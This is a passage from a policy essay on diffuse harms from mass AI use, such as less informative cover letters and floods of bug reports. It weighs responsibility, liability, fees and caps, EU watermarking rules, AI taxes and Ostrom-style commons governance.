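In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes a single mother who loses her home because rents are high, cheap apartments are far from work and landlords want a large deposit. The landlords, employers and other tenants may all have followed the law and treated her decently. Young calls this a structural injustice and argues that everyone whose actions contribute to it shares responsibility for it, but that contributing doesn't make them guilty. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by joining with others to change the conditions that produce the harm. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to act together.

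On this view, an applicant may use a chatbot but should support a better way of choosing people, such as a work trial in place of letters. Employers and job sites should do more because they have more power over how hiring works. The approach fits the cover-letter problem well, since one applicant would achieve little by not using a chatbot.

Young's account has two weaknesses here. Young had in mind conditions that threaten large groups of people with deprivation or domination, and a less informative cover letter seldom does that. The situation of able newcomers who can't get a first job comes closer. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that responsibility cannot stay forward-looking forever. If people ought to act and years later have done nothing, it is fair to blame them.

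### The politics of blaming users

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that blaming individual users also shields companies and governments. Their example is OpenAI's short notice telling people to check ChatGPT's answers, which leaves users to deal with errors built into the technology. They also object to "AI shaming," in which critics treat people who use AI as lazy or dishonest. Nearly half of American workers say they hide their AI use to avoid judgment.

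Maitra and colleagues argue for choosing between individual and political responsibility, rather than demanding both, mainly because public attention is limited. Research on climate change suggests that talk of personal habits tends to crowd out talk of policy. Whether the same happens with AI is untested. Most of their examples, such as energy use and companion chatbots, involve a company whose choices are open to criticism. With cover letters, the employer and the job site also make choices.

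Maitra and colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility, and that courts rightly penalize lawyers who cite cases AI has invented. Blame is sensible here because the user can easily prevent the error. A scientist who submits unchecked references, which arXiv now punishes with a one-year ban, could have checked them alone and with little effort. But a single job applicant can't restore the value of cover letters, however hard they try.

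### Why a lawsuit would fail

Liability law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, works well when one careless driver causes a crash but poorly when many drivers together cause a traffic jam. A plaintiff normally has to identify a defendant and prove that the defendant's wrongful act caused the plaintiff a loss.

An able applicant who nets 79 instead of 90 would have trouble with every step of a legal claim. Hundreds of other applicants contributed to the loss, and nobody can reliably tell from a letter which of them used AI. The usual test of causation is whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's act, and nearly all of it would have happened without any one rival's. Competing for a job with a well-written letter is also not a legal wrong.

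Courts have sometimes relaxed these rules. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she couldn't tell which company had made it. The California Supreme Court let her sue several manufacturers and said each could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. That solved the problem of the unknown defendant in a case where the injured person was known. Thousands of graduates whose letters count for slightly less can't show which of them missed a job because of it, and US federal courts generally turn away people whose complaint is shared equally by everyone else.

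A class action, in which many people sue together, makes small claims worth the cost of a lawyer, but it doesn't help when no one committed a wrongful act.

### Lessons from environmental law

*Beyond the individual* addresses harms that have no plaintiff. Smuha's distinction between individual, collective and societal harm matters here because most legal remedies protect only people who can show a loss of their own. Small losses aren't worth a lawsuit, and Smuha identifies two other problems. People often don't know that an AI system has harmed them, and they may have agreed to its use because it benefits them, without regard to its effect on others. This second problem fits the applicant with a chatbot fairly well.

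Pollution poses similar difficulties, since it builds up from many small acts and the damage may appear years later. From European environmental law, Smuha takes three kinds of remedy:

- Developers and users of AI systems that could affect society would have to assess the effects in advance, publish the result and let the public comment.
- An independent agency would monitor AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment.
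- Anyone could demand information about AI projects in government, take part in decisions about them, and challenge unlawful ones in court, without proving a personal loss.

The monitoring agency is the best fit for diffuse harms. Freelancer.com records applications and callbacks for its own jobs, but no public body does so for the whole labor market. An agency could also detect a decline early, when a response might still help. Smuha acknowledges that interests such as the rule of law are harder to measure than air pollution.

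The right to go to court would do less, because it applies mainly to public decisions. A citizen could challenge a city that adopts an unlawful system for assessing welfare claims, but thousands of people who polish their letters with AI make no decision that a court could overturn. An impact assessment also works only if someone can foresee the effect. Freelancer.com might have predicted that its Bid Writer would make proposals less informative, but a company that releases a general chatbot can't easily predict how it will affect every institution that relies on writing.

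Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, so if every applicant acts reasonably, the loss of signal value may not count as harm, however large it is. One could reply that the wrong is the failure to regulate, but that makes the government responsible rather than the people who use AI.

One criticism of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act was that it assessed each system separately and ignored the cumulative effect of widespread use. The proposal also gave citizens no right to complain. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 lets anyone with reason to suspect a breach complain to a national authority, but a diffuse harm can arise without any breach.

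### Should AI developers pay?

Developers seem obvious parties to hold responsible because they are few, they profit from the use, and millions of the acts in question pass through their products. Kolt argues that developers now lack a reason to prevent slow losses, and liability would give them one. Lawyers often favor placing responsibility on the "least-cost avoider," the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) list this among the factors to consider, but they also warn that rules become blunter the further up the supply chain they apply, from users toward chipmakers.

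A serious objection to having chatbots refuse to write cover letters is that refusal is blunt. A developer can't tell an able applicant who wants to save an hour from a less able one who wants to appear able, or either of them from a good programmer who writes poor English. Refusal would turn away all three, and a determined applicant could switch to another company's model or run a free one at home. The job site or the employer can often act more easily. Freelancer.com knew which proposals its own tool had written and could have told employers, and an employer can replace the letter with a short test.

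A suit against developers would still have to prove causation. Even on Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the site's own tool from ChatGPT's. A court would have to divide the loss among several companies, the job site and other changes in the market.

Liability would account only for the losses. In the example with one kind of post, a universal chatbot leaves each able applicant 11 worse off and every other applicant 19 better off. A developer that had to compensate the able applicants but could not collect from those who gained might withdraw a tool that leaves applicants better off in total. With two kinds of post, each able applicant loses 30 and nobody gains, so making the developer pay each of them 30 would match the harm exactly. A judge would need to know which version was closer to the real labor market, and Galdin and Silbert's simulation of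 a single website could not show that.

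## Which rules can act on a harm without a culprit

A rule can reduce a harm without finding anyone guilty. For example, arXiv limits everyone to two papers a month. But whoever makes the rule must control something that many users depend on. An archive controls what it accepts, a government can bind the companies that sell AI, and those companies control their products. Each can help with some of the seven cases but can do little about the others.

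### A fee or a cap

An overloaded office can charge for each request or cap the number it accepts. If it knew what every request was worth to its sender, the choice wouldn't matter, because for any cap there is a fee that leads to the same number of requests. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator doesn't have that information.

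In this invented example, an office must set its rule before it knows whether a day will be slow or busy, and the two are equally likely. On a slow day, the most eager sender would pay up to $110 to send a request, the next $109, and so on. On a busy day, the amounts start at $130.

If each request costs other people $30 in delays, regardless of how many are sent, a fee of $30 is ideal. People then send only the requests worth more than $30 to them, which means 80 on a slow day and 100 on a busy one. The best single cap for both kinds of day is 90, but it turns away ten worthwhile requests on busy days and lets in ten that aren't worth the delay on slow days.

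Now suppose the office can easily handle 90 requests, but each one beyond that costs other people $100. A cap of 90 is ideal. The best fee is $40, which brings in 90 requests on busy days but only 70 on slow ones, when the office has room for 20 more.

| | Every request costs others $30 | Only requests beyond the 90th cost others anything, $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 90 | $50 lost per day | Nothing lost |
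| Best fee | Nothing lost | $305 lost per day |

When the values and harms follow straight lines, Weitzman's result is

advantage of a fee over a cap = σ² × (*b* − *d*) / (2*b*²)

Here *b* is how fast the value of a request falls from one sender to the next, *d* is how fast the harm per request rises, and σ² is the variance in what requests are worth. In the first case, *b* is 1, *d* is 0 and σ² is 100, which gives the $50 in the table. If the harm rises faster than the value falls, a cap is better.

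A complaints office near capacity is like the second case, because each extra request delays everyone more than the one before. Cover letters are closer to the first, since the harm from one more letter doesn't grow as more are sent. That favors charging a fee, but many applicants have no income, and an employer that kept the fees could profit by advertising jobs it didn't mean to fill.

The limits at arXiv and ICLR apply to each person, so the total can still grow and they are not caps in Weitzman's sense. A cap on the total also needs a rule for deciding who gets in. The example assumes that the 90 people who care most get in, but a first-come rule would favor whoever can write fastest, and with AI almost anyone can write fast.

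A fee favors people with money. US federal courts charge about $400 to file a civil case and can waive the fee for people who can't afford it. The fee did not stop the rise in lawsuits filed without lawyers, because AI reduced the effort of filing, which had been the larger obstacle for many people.

### When a deposit helps

A refundable deposit costs a sender money only if the request turns out to be worthless. It therefore suits institutions that receive too many worthless requests, provided they can identify them reliably. It does little for an institution that receives too many good requests, because the institution has to return the deposits and still do the work.

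The curl project has had both problems. In 2025, a deposit might have discouraged people from sending reports about functions that didn't exist. But suppose the project had required a $50 deposit for each of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanning service sent in November 2026. If the project had refunded the deposit for any real bug, the sender would have lost $200 of the $2,250. If it had refunded the deposit only for confirmed vulnerabilities, the sender would have lost $2,000. The second rule would deter more reports, including reports of real bugs that the project wants to fix.

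An institution that keeps forfeited deposits also gains from rejecting people, so it should pass the money to someone else.

### Testing people where AI can't stand in

A fee or a deposit doesn't help an employer find out who wrote a letter. The most direct way to restore signal value is to test people under supervision, as Princeton now does in exams and some employers do in work trials. No law is necessary, because the institution that pays for the test also gets the information. But supervised tests are harder for people who live far away, care for children or can't take a day off from their current job.

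An institution can also let people use AI and record how they do it. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, written for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) expects schools to increasingly use self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read. A log shows whether a student asked for a finished essay or for criticism of a draft. This approach preserves some of the benefit of AI and makes sense where graduates will use AI at work. However, students may be reluctant to ask basic questions if they know their teacher will read them, and they can still use another chatbot at home.

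### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Governments have mostly legislated about more visible harms. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Their guide sorts AI harms into misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm, though they acknowledge that the list is incomplete. A decline in how much employers can learn from cover letters doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

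The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because its Article 50 covers AI-generated text in general. Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, gave companies whose systems were already on the market until December 2 to meet the marking requirement. That deadline has also passed.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a way that machines can detect. They don't have to mark source code, very short texts, or the results of standard editing. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

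People and organizations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to add a visible label, but only to deepfakes and to text that informs the public about matters of public interest. They don't need to label such text if a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it. Academic peer review counts as review, but a spelling check doesn't.

The visible label therefore hardly applies to the seven cases. A cover letter, an essay or a complaint doesn't inform the public, and a peer-reviewed paper is exempt. The hidden mark could matter more, because it remains when an applicant pastes the text into a form.

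### How a text watermark works

Most large providers have chosen to mark text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, which Google DeepMind developed from work that computer scientist Scott Aaronson began in 2022. A language model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey," and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check how often the words match the choices the key produces.

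Suppose a passage contains 100 such choices, and that human writing matches the key half the time by chance while watermarked writing matches it 70 percent of the time. These figures are invented. A detector that flags passages with at least 62 matches will wrongly flag about 1 percent of human passages and catch about 97 percent of watermarked ones. In a passage with only 25 choices, an equally strict detector would need at least 19 matches and would catch only about a third of watermarked passages.

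Editing can hide most passages from the detector. Suppose each word choice depends on the four words before it, and someone changes a quarter of the words at random. A choice keeps its match with the key only if that word and the four before it all survive, which happens 24 percent of the time (0.75 to the fifth power). The average number of matches falls from 70 to about 55, and the detector catches only about 9 percent of the passages.

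OpenAI's real watermark has the same weakness. With a target of wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of human text, the detector detects about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words). That falls to 17 percent after someone changes a quarter of the words, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

In the invented course where 35 students used a chatbot and 65 did not, a detector with these rates would catch 28 of the 35 if they handed in the text unchanged, but only six if they edited it. Across three such courses, it would also flag about two innocent students in total. Chatbot text would be easier to detect in longer essays, but the students who escaped detection would still mostly be those who knew to edit.

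Puccetti found that no existing marking method meets all the requirements of the AI Act. If a mark survives editing, someone can change a text's meaning and leave the mark in place, so that a company's model appears to have written something it didn't. A digital signature in a file's metadata is very hard to forge but easy to delete.

Each company can also detect only its own mark. Puccetti suggests a central service that would send a text to every participating company's detector, but the companies would have to agree to this. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, said three days ago that he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detection tools.

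### Why a mark does not restore the signal

Even with a perfect detector, an employer would learn only that AI was involved in a letter. If everyone uses AI for their letters, the detector will flag every one, and the employer will be no better informed than before.

A perfect mark could help if able applicants went back to writing unaided. In the earlier example with one kind of post, an able applicant who did this would get 100 and spend 10 in effort, netting 90 instead of the 79 that everyone nets with a chatbot. Employers would soon treat a marked letter as a sign of lower ability and pay 60 for it. This would restore the original outcome, in which the two applicants in a pair net 150 together. That is less than the 158 they net when everyone uses a chatbot, but more than the 120 they net in that case when there are two kinds of post.

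The mark would also have to be hard to remove. A less able applicant who removes it gets 100, minus 1 for using the chatbot and minus the effort of removal. That beats the 60 they would get without a letter unless removal takes more than 39 in effort, which is nearly as much as the 50 it would take them to write the letter unaided. In reality, a few minutes of rewording may be enough, and an applicant can also use a free model that adds no mark.

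The absence of a watermark therefore proves little, and its presence can be misleading. Anthropic says that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the full mark because the model chooses every word. A Korean biologist who writes a paper in Korean and has Claude translate it would produce the same mark as someone who asked Claude for the whole paper. An editor who rejected papers on suspicion because of the mark would turn away many of the scientists who gain most from AI.

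Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about companies that use AI to clean up or translate their press releases. The exception for standard editing doesn't fully protect them. CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow, points out that the law neither requires nor forbids a mark in such cases.

Coverage is also patchy. Anthropic adds its mark worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit it to Europe. According to Rijo, OpenAI planned in October to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks and let business customers elsewhere opt in. The think tank CEPA notes that the United States has no federal watermarking rule, and that California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. An American employer will therefore receive marked letters written with some chatbots and unmarked letters written with others.

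Marks are more useful where nobody has a reason to remove them. A blogger who posts a chatbot's article seldom tries to hide its origin from an AI company's web crawler, so developers who shared their detectors could filter much AI text out of their training data. A public agency could also use detectors to estimate how much of the writing in job applications or court filings comes from AI. An estimate for a large group can be accurate even if the results for individual documents are not, as long as the agency knows roughly how often people edit AI text.

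### Taxes on AI

A tax works without proof of who caused a particular harm. Economists call a tax Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, if it makes people pay for the harm their choices do to others. Such a tax changes behavior without banning anything, so the people who value the activity most can continue.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several recent American proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund financed by technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax with attention to the energy that data centers use. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

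These proposals would mainly share out AI's profits or address the strain on power grids. None would charge people according to how their use of AI affects others. The closest idea is a tax on tokens, the word fragments AI companies count when they bill customers. Economists have discussed such a tax as a source of public revenue.

A token tax would be a poor way to reduce diffuse harms, because the harm has little to do with the number of tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token cover letter costs half a cent, so even doubling the price would deter nobody. Raising the letter's cost to about $1 would take a tax of about $2,000 per million tokens. A programmer whose AI agent used a million tokens to repair a hospital's software would then pay about $2,000.

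Even a tax on each task would apply to helpful and harmful uses alike. In the collaboration game with strong collapse, half the people use AI for work they would otherwise do themselves, and the average payoff is 2.25. Suppose the government taxes each use at 0.375 and returns the revenue to everyone equally. Using AI then has a lower payoff than unaided work once more than one person in eight uses it. That is the best possible share, and the average payoff rises to about 2.53. The same tax on meeting transcripts, which nobody would write unaided, would exceed the 0.25 that even the first user gains, so nobody would use AI for them and the average payoff would fall from 0.375 to zero.

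A government could tax tasks at different rates, but people could describe a taxed task as an untaxed one. Faivre and Cen add that it is hard to decide what counts as AI. They ask, for example, whether electricity for search results is AI-related if the results later help train a model. Companies may also move their computing to places with lower taxes. A tax that raised chatbot prices would be hardest on people who can't afford alternatives such as a lawyer or a writing coach.

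A tax can still help by raising money. Faivre and Cen argue that the revenue could pay for oversight, which is often underfunded, and that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority when other AI laws are stuck. Governments could also spend the revenue on public knowledge. This avoids the difficulty of judging private uses of AI, because anyone can check whether a public answer is correct.

But payment attracts people who only want the money, as curl's bug bounty did. A fund for public answers would probably have to pay only for answers that experts have confirmed or many people have found useful, and experts' time is also scarce.

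### What AI companies can do

AI companies see far more of the pattern than anyone else. An applicant sees one letter and an employer sees a few hundred, but a company that runs a popular chatbot could count how many cover letters it writes in a week and how similar they are.

Some of the companies' published guidelines consider effects that arise across many users. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, notes that Claude talks with people at a massive scale. It adds that because all copies of a model share the same weights, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to help people think well by their own standards.

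One exercise in Anthropic's constitution is to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best policy for responding to all of them. Anthropic uses it mainly for requests that a few people might misuse, but it also fits diffuse harms. If 1,000 applicants, half of them able, all get the cover letter they ask for, they gain 4,000 in total in the example with one kind of post but lose 15,000 in the example with two. The exercise therefore gives the right answer only if the model correctly identifies which kind of labor market the applicants are in.

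The companies' safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if the harm is measurable, either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and severe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The decline of cover letters does not qualify because it is gradual and employers can replace letters with something else. A collapse of common knowledge could qualify, but nobody has measured one.

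AI companies have also taken small steps to make their products' answers more varied. In November 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a choice of preset styles, including professional, candid and quirky. These styles change the tone more than the ideas, but the experiment with ten AI characters suggests that writers need different plots to start from. Developers could vary the plots without asking users to choose, for example by giving different people different first suggestions.

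Watermarks could slightly reduce variety. If the key and the preceding words determine each word choice, two people whose texts reach the same few words, with the same options, get the same next word. The Google tests that Anthropic cites found no difference in quality between watermarked and unwatermarked answers, but ratings of individual answers can't show whether different users' texts have become more alike.

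### Why one company or one person can't do it alone

OpenAI's first text watermark illustrates the risk a company takes by acting alone. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in 2024 that the watermark had been ready for about a year but the company was divided over whether to release it. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. If they had switched to a competitor, OpenAI would have lost customers and the amount of unmarked text would hardly have changed.

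Article 50 weakens this objection because competitors must mark their text too. Anthropic and about 190 others signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply. The European Commission lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, but the company is now introducing it. A joint rule can therefore change what companies do even when they doubt its value.

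Communities can also make joint rules themselves, without a regulator. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter.

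Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource tended to meet eight conditions. Everyone knows who may use the resource. The rules suit local circumstances, and the people they affect can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and grow with repeated offenses, and people can settle disputes cheaply. The government accepts the group's right to organize, and in large systems, smaller groups each govern a part.

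These conditions help explain which of the seven cases have produced joint rules so far:

| Group | Do members know who belongs? | Can they see each other's use? | Can they make a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's faculty | Yes | Yes, the university records all grades | Yes, by a vote |
| Authors at one conference | Yes, for each meeting | They can count papers but not see AI use | Mostly through the organizers |
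| Job applicants | No | No | No, only employers or job sites can |
| Programmers who stop posting in public | No | No | No |
| Large AI companies | Yes | Partly, since each detects only its own mark | Yes, with a government behind them |

Harvard's cap on A's meets most of the conditions. Like the Törbel rule, it is also easy to check, since anyone with access to the records can count A's, just as villagers could count cows. ICLR's limit on papers without a qualified reviewer resembles the Törbel rule in another way, because it ties the reviewing authors ask for to the reviewing they can provide. A conference could go further and require each team to write as many reviews as its papers need. But authors could then have a chatbot write the reviews, a loophole the Törbel rule didn't have.

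arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI output departs from Ostrom's pattern, because the first offense brings a heavy penalty. Ostrom argued that a light first penalty reminds people who have slipped that others are watching, without driving them away. arXiv has hundreds of thousands of authors who mostly don't know each other, so a reminder may have less effect there than in a village, but a shorter first suspension would make mistaken bans less costly and might be easier to enforce.

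Job applicants meet almost none of the conditions. They don't know their rivals, can't see who used a chatbot and rarely compete with the same people twice. They also can't watch the shared resource decline, as villagers can when a pasture is overgrazed, because only employers can tell how much a letter still reveals. A job site knows its members, sees every application and can ban accounts, so it can impose a limit or a short test that applicants couldn't arrange among themselves. But it may have little reason to do so if it also sells a tool that writes the letters, as Freelancer.com does.

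There are few enough AI companies that they could agree on shared rules, and some rules, such as sharing detectors, would cost them little. They would be less willing to limit the accuracy of their advice, the remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues derive for knowledge collapse. Competition authorities might also object, because an agreement among rivals to make their products worse resembles a cartel, whatever its purpose.
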